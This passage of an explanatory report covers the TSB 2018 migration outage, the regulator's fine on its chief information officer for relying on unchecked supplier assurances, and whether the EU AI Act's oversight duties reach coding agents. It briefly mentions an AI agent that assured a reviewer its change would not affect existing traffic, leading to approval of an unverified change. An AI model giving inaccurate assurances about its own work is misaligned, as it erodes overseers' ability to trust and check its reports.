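The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for British banks in 2016, requires firms to assign certain responsibilities to named senior managers. The Bank of England gives compliance with its outsourcing rules as an example. TSB, a retail bank, split that responsibility between two managers, and Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was in charge of the main technology supplier.

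TSB's 2018 outage did not involve AI. The bank was moving its customers to a new platform built by SABIS, a group of companies owned by TSB's Spanish parent, with help from many subcontractors. On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Abarca then wrote a memo recommending that the bank go ahead, in which he said TSB could rely on this confirmation. The bank switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches.

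The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) says the letter's assurances from SABIS and its subcontractors were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than facts about completed work. Some tests were still unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter, and the subcontractors had attached caveats. Abarca relied on the subcontractors' confirmations without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. His memo gave the matter one paragraph and didn't include the letter, which the board never received. He also hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had gone live earlier.

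The PRA fined Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. It was the authority's first action against a senior manager under these conduct rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. Two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and some waited more than six months for normal service, Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports.

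The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca for failing to take the "reasonable steps" required of a senior manager, not for the outage itself. He hadn't written the faulty code or configured the servers, and the regulator credits him with a leading part in the decision to postpone an earlier switchover. A manager who had questioned the letter, found convincing answers and still suffered an outage would have had a good defence.

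Abarca, like the reviewer at the train-ticket company, accepted an assurance about work he hadn't checked. The reviewer approved a route because the agent had written that existing traffic would not be affected. But Abarca had two weeks between the letter and the switchover, a staff, and the authority to demand evidence, whereas the reviewer had a queue of changes. If a bank's agents caused a similar outage today, the regulator would probably ask the responsible manager how they knew that review was working. "Every change had an approval" would be a weak answer if nobody had ever tested whether reviewers caught faulty changes.

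The fine came almost five years after the outage. A bank relying on a log that expires after 180 days would have lost most of its evidence by then, including any that might have helped the manager.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers coding agents

Two duties in the EU's AI Act would suit coding agents well. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Similarly, Romanchuk and Bondar say a reviewer needs both the authority to decide and the capacity to understand.

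But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Farrag and Saber find nothing in the act's classification that puts coding agents in that group. An agent that writes firewall rules for an online shop is ordinarily exempt from them. Some agents may be covered, because the high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. Writing Terraform files for such infrastructure doesn't by itself make an agent a safety component, but a company that used an agent as one would need legal advice. For a European bank whose agent changes its payment network, the duty to control that change therefore comes mainly from DORA.
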